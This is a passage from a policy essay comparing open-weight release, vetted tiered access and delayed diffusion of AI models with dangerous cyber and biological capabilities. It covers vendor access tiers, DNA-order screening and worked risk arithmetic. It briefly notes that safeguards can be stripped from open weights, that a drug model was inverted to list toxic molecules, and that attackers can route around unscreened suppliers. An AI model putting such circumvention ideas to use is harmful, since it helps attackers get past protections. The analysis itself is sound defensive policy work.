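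Many of the signers would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and start-ups can avoid paying a closed provider's prices. Google and OpenAI have less to gain, because both still depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios notes in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But signing didn't oblige them to publish any weights.

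Anthropic also sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of staying away to protect that business. Amodei denied this in a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to reduce misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

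Much of the letter is about economics. The signers argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, push prices down, and free customers from dependence on one provider. Amodei agrees with most of this. The signers also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique that lawmakers shouldn't confuse with theft. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but he too prefers targeted measures to a general ban on open weights.

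The main disagreement is about security. The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights after publishing them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.

This is a good reason to give defenders capable models, but those models don't need open weights. A hospital could use a closed service, unless the service refuses the work, costs too much or can't receive the hospital's confidential data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for this kind of sensitive work and for authorised security testing.

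The signers also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule could work for online fraud, where regulators can learn from early cases, but it would be a bad one for engineered pandemics, because the first one might kill millions. The signers write about cyberattacks but never mention biological weapons. Those are Amodei's main example in his reply, and he fears that defence against them would lag years behind attack.

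### Do defenders outnumber attackers?

Nearly every organisation with a computer has something to defend, and Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need tools like Mythos. Far fewer people break into computers for a living. So if a developer widens access, the next person or organisation to gain it is much more likely to be a defender than an attacker.

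Suppose one in every 10,000 new holders uses the model for an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the attack does $10 million of damage. The other 9,999 offset this damage if they prevent an average of about $1,000 each, which seems achievable for a security team with a good flaw-finding model. But if the attack is a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, they have to prevent an average of about $1 billion each. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same ratio of defenders to attackers can justify wide access to one capability and not to another.

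One defender can also protect many people, since someone who reports a flaw to the maintainers of a widely used program may protect everyone who installs the repair. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has failed to repair, and many defenders lack the money or staff to keep up. Stamos mentions that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, reportedly spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its own code. A small hospital couldn't afford that even if Anthropic offered the model to everyone.

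Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and would test each model before release to find out which it favors. The answer depends on how much damage the average new defender prevents compared with how much the average new attacker causes, not just on how many of each there are.

### Do more eyes make models safer?

The signers of the open-weights letter compare open models with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. In the 1980s most people in the industry believed that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the American military uses it. The signers conclude that openness can be more secure than secrecy, and that outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and develop better safeguards.

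Open weights let outsiders retrain a model, study its internal workings and repeat each other's tests without the developer's permission. They can't do these things through a closed service, so if a closed model fails in a way its developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to admit, outsiders may never find out.

But the comparison with software has two weak points. Programmers can often find a flaw by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights in this way. Users of open-source software also generally want flaws repaired, whereas someone misusing a model has no reason to switch to a safer version and can keep the old copy or strip the safeguards out of the new one. The signers partly acknowledge this second point when they write that modified versions are hard to reverse.

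Open-source software also gives mixed evidence. Stamos says that people with AI tools are now finding flaws in code that experts had examined for 10 to 20 years, and that someone who knows a little about security can probably find ten in an obscure open-source program. Human readers had therefore missed a great deal, which is a reason to give defenders AI but less clearly a reason to publish its weights.

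For misuse, the claim that many eyes make models safer depends on whether anyone can build safeguards that keep working when a user tries to remove them. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, though he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on new training methods that might make open models safer.

### Closed providers as single points of failure

The signers warn that thieves can breach a closed provider, and that relying on a few such providers creates "single points of failure". The June shutdown is their best example, although it involved a government order and not a theft. A single letter to one company cut off a model's customers worldwide within a few hours.

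Few businesses relied on Fable, but Stamos expects that company systems would have gone down everywhere if Anthropic had lost Opus 4.8 instead. He recommends a blog post in which Niels Provos, a retired Google security engineer, argues that companies will now want an open-weight model as a backup. No government can switch off a copy that a company already has on its own machines.

Opponents can reply that a backup needn't be open. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, and customers could also have turned to another closed provider. Opponents also value being able to withdraw a model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable, add a new classifier and return it to everyone, but as Amodei points out, nobody can withdraw weights after release.

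Both sides are right, because they are considering different failures. Suppose a hospital can use any of three models, each of which has a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day. If they fail independently, all three are unavailable on only one day in a million. Now suppose three companies hold a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance of letting a criminal steal it this year. The chance of at least one theft is about 3%. The hospital needs only one working model and the criminal needs only one stolen copy, so additional holders make both reliable service and misuse more likely.

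The first calculation fails if a single event can disable all three models at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a US government order to every American provider would be one. Whether a customer needs open weights as protection therefore depends on how likely such an order is and whether a less capable open model would be good enough in an emergency.

### Who gains power from restriction

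Some supporters of wide access would object to having only a few closed providers even if those providers never failed, because whoever decides who may use a powerful model gains power over everyone who needs it.

The partial restoration of Mythos 5 in June is an example. Lutnick approved a list of organisations that could use the model and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government had been in conflict with Anthropic since earlier that year, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Stamos suggests that the officials behind the June order may have panicked about something they didn't fully understand, or may have been punishing a company they disliked. There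 is no proof of the second explanation, but a government that can cut off any model by private letter is able to punish a company that way.

Restricting access can also give companies power. Mishcon de Reya warns that it may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. In August, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter on cyber defence that "no single company should control the future", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*. In the same letter, on OpenAI's website, they ask developers for "responsible model access" with particular support for defenders of critical infrastructure, which is closer to selected access than to openness.

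Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he doesn't think open weights are the answer. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Publishing other models wouldn't prevent that, so he would try to keep advanced chips away from such governments.

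Open weights also spread power less widely than they might seem to. Stamos counts only three big American companies and four or five Chinese laboratories as serious competitors, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars. He notes that GLM-5.2, which he considered the best open-weight model for many coding tasks in June, was too large to run on ordinary home hardware. Most users would have to rent computing power, and the developer could decide not to publish the next version. But users could choose between many hosts, and no single host could take the model off the market. How much this choice protects people depends on whether power over AI comes mainly from owning the models or from owning the chips and data centres.

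### The encryption precedent

Supporters of wide access often compare AI to encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case without charging him.

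Under US export controls, American companies shipped deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers, while foreign programmers wrote strong encryption themselves. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weakened encryption, so a policy meant to protect Americans was still putting them at risk.

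In June 2026, the Commerce Department again used export law to control software, and American customers again lost out. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how most people use AI models. Foreign competitors benefited too. The Chinese company Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, which it cited as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models.

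But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can use it to hide his messages, which is a real problem for the police, but it won't get him into a hospital's computers, whereas a model that writes exploits might. The precedent is therefore good evidence that controls on software tend to leak and can hurt the country that imposes them, but poor evidence about what happens when a tool for attack becomes widely available.

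Stamos seems to accept this difference. He would let models find flaws, which is already easy, but he supports written rules for models that can produce complete working exploits. He doesn't expect such rules to matter for long, because he thinks Chinese open-weight models will be well past Mythos within a year.

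## The case for selecting who gets access

Supporters of selective access think the risk depends more on who has the capability than on how many people have it, so they focus on telling defenders from attackers.

### Lending the tool without the weights

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) described the method that most selected access now relies on. It starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. Someone with the files can copy, inspect and change them. But a developer can also let people use a model in certain ways without giving them its files.

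Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them its files. The developer sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and must also stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Both are easier when the model stays on the developer's servers.

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers were mostly debating which findings to publish and which to withhold. He doubts that withholding some findings can work for a technology with both good and bad uses, because people will either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it however they like. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full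 use of the model.

A developer that runs its model as a service can block people who break the rules and give different users different capabilities. When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, it allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Even a well-run service turns some honest people away. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell (2023) ask when that is justified. They regard restricting a capability as a blunt measure because it comes long before any harm, whereas society usually waits for a crime and punishes it. A developer who sees a question about how best to hack a network can't tell whether it comes from a criminal or from the network's own security team.

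They would therefore restrict a capability only if the potential harm is large, later measures such as limiting the damage or punishing the culprit are insufficient, and there is a way to reduce misuse without losing much legitimate use.

Toxic chemicals meet these conditions fairly well. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug discovery model so that it looked for poisonous molecules. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 within a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such models only through a service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists working on countermeasures. Spear phishing, sending fraudulent messages tailored to their victims, is a harder case because the messages can look like ordinary marketing. For this, Anderljung and Hazell put more weight on logging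 suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them.

To compare the harm prevented with the benefit lost, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

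If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits, leaving aside the expense of running it.

In the earlier example, one new holder in 10,000 does $10 million of damage and the others prevent $1,000 each. Harm and benefit are about equal, so the value ratio is about 1, and shutting everybody out achieves nothing on balance. If vetting has a 90% chance of turning the attacker away and wrongly turns away 5% of the defenders, on average it prevents $9 million of damage and loses $500,000 of benefit, a ratio of 18. Vetting would then be better than either open access or a ban. If it turned away 90% of both groups, the ratio would fall back to about 1.

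The error rates are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them. The average harm of a misuse is also little more than a guess for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### One dangerous holder among 10,000

The formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe shows why the choice of holders can matter so much. Suppose 10,000 people hold a capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is about 1%. Then one more person gains access, whose own chance is 10%:

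P = 1 − (0.999999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 11%

This one person adds as much risk as about 105,000 more people like the first 10,000.

Shrinking the group without regard to who stays would do little here. If the developer reduced it to 101 people, including the dangerous one, the risk would fall only to 10%. If the developer removed only the dangerous person, the risk would return to 1%.

The developer doesn't know which applicant is dangerous. If its checks would catch such a person nine times out of ten, the total risk with that person among the applicants is about 2%. The example also depends on the holders posing very unequal risks. When every remaining holder poses the same small risk, better vetting can't lower the total, and only the number of holders matters.

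### How the current schemes work

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tighter limits on access to more capable models. Anyone could use deliberately limited models, even anonymously. Users would have to register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, for approved purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI run similar schemes, but they often vary the safeguards on one model instead of offering a different model at each level.

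Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners used the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

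The split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June let Anthropic offer the public nearly the same abilities in Fable as in Mythos. Both models are now at version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. The company attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards, which by this measure hinder scientists only slightly. The safeguards hinder security teams more. At Fable's launch, an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and might route some legitimate security work away from the model.

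OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. The tiers below come from the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
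| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
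| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, simulated attacks, writing exploits |

An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or credit for a recently reported flaw. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and limits outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

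Both companies also set rules for how people log in, because anyone who steals a login becomes an unvetted holder. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, and existing users had until 1 October 2026 to get one or lose access. Starting 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier would require login methods that resist phishing and ban long-lived access keys for software.

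Some safeguards remain after approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all tiers, and it keeps its biology safeguards in place for people with cyber approval. At OpenAI, approved users have to switch Daybreak on, and only Red users get fewer refusals from the company's most capable general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

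Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, by default for 30 days with Mythos models, though some organisations are exempt. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which customers must request separately. An exemption may be reasonable for a bank with confidential code, but it makes the developer less likely to notice a user it should never have approved. Anthropic plans to solve this with automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own systems.

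Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Letting customers use the model without permission is also grounds for removal. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit for one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Withdrawing access is most useful against somebody who misuses a model repeatedly, because it can prevent further attacks after the first. It can't recall an exploit that the user has already saved. To prevent a catastrophe that takes only one successful attempt, the developer would have to notice the preparations.

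### Giving defenders the better model first

Wide access gives attackers and defenders the same tools. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "the bad scenario", though he thinks it would be worse if attackers had the better model. He was responding to a line in Politico about stopping a bad guy with a dangerous model by making sure the good guys have it too.

His reasoning is mostly about timing. If both sides get a model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish their fixes. Suppose attackers need a week to exploit a new kind of flaw and a hospital needs two months to install the fix. If both sides start together, the hospital is exposed for about seven weeks, so a head start of that length would protect it.

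Mowshowitz also thinks attackers used to be short of talent, because most skilled people don't want to be criminals. If AI does the skilled work, a criminal group can grow as fast as its money allows, and successful attacks bring in more money. He doubts that better tools will eventually make everything secure, and argues that even if they do, defenders still have to get through the period before that.

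In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon agree that a head start for defenders is useful. AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, because developers have to test each patch before releasing it. A faulty update can do widespread damage, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Ee and Kraprayoon call favouring defenders "differential access", a term from *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an earlier report they worked on. The options in that report range from promoting access, through managing it, to denying it by default.

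This is a good argument for giving defenders a model early, but a weaker one for permanently keeping it from everyone else. A head start also protects only organisations that use it, or whose suppliers do, and it disappears if attackers have an equally good model.

### Defenders who don't get in

Small organisations are the most likely to miss out on access. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's launch partners are among the most advanced companies in software, while many hospitals, water utilities and port authorities have spent too little on security for years. Many of these stayed safe because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attacks could end that.

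Selective access can help some of them indirectly, through the fixes that partners such as Apple and the Linux Foundation release. Anthropic's rules also let an approved security firm use Claude on behalf of its customers, who receive a report or repaired code but don't use the model themselves. One firm could serve hundreds of small hospitals this way.

Money is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to critical infrastructure, nonprofits and maintainers, but doesn't guarantee that applicants will receive them. Credits also don't pay for a person who can supervise the tool and install repairs without shutting down a hospital's equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments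 help pay for tools suited to places like hospitals and for engineers who can set them up.

Vetting favours established companies. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, an in-house team can show a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its company's annual report, which large firms already have. A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify with two certified testers and proof of recent work, but it must have been in business for a year. Individuals can't join that tier. Saxe warns in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that tighter restrictions make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to invent new defences. They can still use the defensive tier, so the restrictions mainly affect those who need to write attacks to test a defence.

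An organisation's country can also affect whether it gets access. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the first Glasswing group as weighted heavily towards large US firms, though important software and infrastructure exist in many countries. Anthropic later expanded the project to organisations in more than 15 countries. Under its October rules, it may refuse an applicant for reasons that include the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Those concerns are sensible for a company that must obey an intelligence service, but they also mean that a hospital can be refused because of where it is, however honest its staff are. OpenAI has proposed extending access to "allied democratic partners", which would still leave out honest organisations in other countries.

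### Many people behind one approval

Anthropic approves organisations, each of which can give multiple people access to the model. By June, Axios had counted more than 200 companies and governments with access to Mythos Preview. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to the Specialized tier, which has the most permissive access. If 200 organisations each filled their 25 places in that tier, 5,000 people would have that access, and any of them could misuse it or lose control of a login.

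The user limits, background checks and company-controlled devices are meant to answer this objection by reducing the number of people with access and giving each of them more to lose. But Defense Access has no default user limit, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user in the organisation. The history of biological weapons is also discouraging. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker, worked in biodefence, the sort of job that would persuade a developer to approve someone.

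Selection still helps if an employee of a vetted bank is much less likely to cause harm than a random member of the public. That seems plausible, but the companies' checks on credentials and devices don't measure it.

### Who decides who is a defender

These schemes leave a private company to decide which organisations can use its best models to protect themselves. The company also benefits from the publicity. Schneier called the April launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and Axios described the two developers as kingmakers.

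Shevlane anticipated this objection and answers that governments can regulate decisions about access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or that an independent body could make those decisions. He also doubts that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. And many tools mostly help people who already have authority. Even if anyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still hold the power to arrest people, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

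Controlling access can restrain even governments, because a developer can refuse one that wants AI for political repression. Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

This is a strong reply to the claim that openness makes everyone equal. It is a weaker reply to a security researcher whose application a company has rejected, because that person needs the tool rather than a vote on the rules. A regulator could require companies to publish their criteria and allow appeals, but a government can abuse that power too, as critics of the suspension in June feared. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be the best home for projects like Glasswing in the medium term. Under its current rules, Anthropic still makes the decision, and the US government takes part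 in the review for the highest tier.

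## The case for delaying access and preparing for its spread

Giving defenders a better model first protects them only until attackers have an equally good one. Helen Toner expects attackers to eventually get any dangerous capability, however carefully its first developer chooses the users. She accepts the weakest-link argument's account of the danger, but not its conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. She would delay the spread and use the time to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

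### Why a fixed level of capability spreads

Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Training the most advanced models takes more chips and money every year, so a government can keep track of the few organisations that can do it. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

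*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example of how access to a capability spreads. By one estimate, the computing to train it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

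Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can coach someone through making smallpox doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. Toner compares this with an imaginary world where a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

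This is an argument against *lasting* restriction, but Toner supports short delays. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want much the same thing. They expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly, and they want to hold back open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose plan she criticises, do propose to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

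### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the most advanced ones. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For computer security, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building AI-based defences into widely used software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes checks on DNA orders, drugs that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better monitoring of disease. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

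Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability, for example by keeping new models private for a time. Researchers can also lengthen it by testing how much a model helps novices with dangerous work, which helps them recognise a danger sooner. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

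Toner thinks that using the newest models to counter attacks made with older ones may work in some cases, but only as part of the preparation. A newer model might design a vaccine against an older model's virus, for instance, but somebody still has to manufacture and distribute it. Some people go further and argue that defenders will always be safe if they have the newest models.

### One chokepoint or many defences

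The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies solely on controlling who can get the models, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

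Suppose, with invented numbers, that restriction alone stops 90% of attacks and lets 10% through. Four weaker defences that each stop half of the attacks reaching them would let through only about 6%, provided they fail independently. If the restriction fails, every attack gets through, but if one of the four defences fails, the other three still stop about 88%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a hospital that can't afford one defence probably can't afford the others.

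Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software testing. Fuzzers are programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. They note that these tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone can download them for free. Defenders also used them, and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Software became safer without any government restricting the tools.

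The example shows that society can absorb a powerful tool for finding flaws, but it's less reassuring about the newest models. A fuzzer may find an input that crashes a program, but turning the crash into a break-in usually takes a skilled person. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help with that step too. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a brief period after the internet spread, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

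Kapoor and Narayanan expect that attempts to restrict AI will gain a few months at most, which makes preparation urgent. Yet they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". A president can restrict a company with a single order, whereas resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. This is a serious problem for their view, which relies on governments to do something they have so far done badly. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments which fail to prepare now will have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

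### From a model to a pandemic

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to prepare. They divide the path from a new AI capability to its damage into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Measures at the first two stages change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation means accepting that a capability exists and has spread, and aiming to reduce the damage at the other three stages through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

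Here is how the stages might look for a person who wants to start a pandemic with a virus built from ordered DNA.

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can coach a novice through the laboratory work | Removing the model's knowledge of virology, or training it to refuse |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to anyone | Releasing it in stages, or only as a service |
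| Use | The attacker follows its advice and orders DNA | *Avoidance:* screening orders, tracking dangerous materials, threatening punishment |
| Initial harm | The virus infects its first victims | *Defence:* protective equipment, cleaner indoor air |
| Impact | The infection spreads around the world | *Remedy:* early detection, vaccines, prepared hospitals |

Unlike restrictions on AI models, the measures in the lower three rows help even if the model's weights are public, and most of them would also help against a natural pandemic.

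Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, then put it into practice and measure how well it works. The third step often goes wrong. They note that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening applies when someone tries to turn a plan on a computer into a physical object. Someone without a sample of a virus needs to have its genetic material made. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, estimates that the materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost under $1,000 today. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before filling, delaying or refusing it.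 Investigators can also use good records to trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer.

The weakest-link argument also applies to screening DNA orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single underregulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. There are about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, and roughly a third are in China.

IFP disagrees, arguing that besides blocking orders, screening deters people who fear an investigation and helps the police find those who try anyway. The guide compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. In IFP's model of DNA orders, going from 10% to 20% of suppliers screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly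 above 50–60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%.

A simpler calculation shows how much the consequences of a refusal matter. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous one. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If refusals have no consequences, five attempts raise that chance to about 81%. If each refusal has an even chance of ending the plot, because the attacker gives up or the police step in, the chance of success never exceeds about 44%, however many times the attacker tries. If only 20% of suppliers screened, that maximum would be about 90%. But if the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance is 100% in every case.

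Screening therefore doesn't have to be universal to be useful, but ChinaTalk's objection is right if attackers can identify the loophole. Even a 44% chance is far too high when one success could cause a pandemic, and IFP accepts that some risk would remain at 80% or 90% coverage.

Governments have been slow to require even this screening. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat in 2006, and five large suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening protocol in 2009. Joining was voluntary. In April 2024 the United States made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the rules.

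The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

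Buyers who take no federal money can still order from any supplier. The policy may also make this loophole easier to find, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker can probably find out too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins also worries about the many older benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't force anyone to replace. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

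Congress could extend the rules to every supplier, and two bills would partly do so. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signers disagree about much else in AI policy. They describe the evidence about present dangers as "genuinely mixed", but they don't think the case for screening depends on that evidence.

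### How much a short buffer protects

A buffer is only useful if defenders can do enough before it ends. Suppose a new model can break into a control system that 1,000 water utilities use. Repairing all of them takes 24 months at a steady rate, and attackers get an equally good model after six. By then, 250 utilities are safe and 750 are still exposed. If the buffer lasts B months and the work takes T months, the share still exposed when the capability spreads is:

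1 − B/T

The exposed share then falls steadily to zero over the remaining T − B months. Utilities are exposed for an average of (T − B)²/(2T) months, counting those that were safe in time as zero.

| Situation | Exposed when the capability spreads | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month buffer, 24 months of work | 75% | 6.8 months |
| The same, but defenders start three months late | 87.5% | 9.2 months |
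| Twelve-month buffer, 24 months of work | 50% | 3 months |
| Six-month buffer, 12 months of work | 50% | 1.5 months |

Doubling the buffer or halving the time the work takes would leave the same number of utilities exposed on the first day, but faster work ends the danger sooner. An early forecast can help as much as a delay. If it lets defenders start six months before the model appears, the result is the same as with a 12-month buffer.

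In practice, repairs don't proceed at a steady rate, since rich organisations usually finish early and poor ones may never finish. A criminal gang can search for utilities that are still exposed, and it will find one whether 500 or 750 remain. The share still exposed is therefore a reasonable guide to harm that adds up across attacks, such as ransom payments, but a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe that takes only one successful attack.

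Computer security has already had such a buffer. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could get ahead before less responsible groups had equivalent models, as CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. "Black October", a wave of critical flaws disclosed in GitLab and other software, followed about six months later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like "the system working", because more people are now repairing software.

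The evidence is hard to interpret. Disclosing a flaw isn't an attack, and a long list of flaws may mean that defenders are using their time well. Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but Lambert warns that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI.

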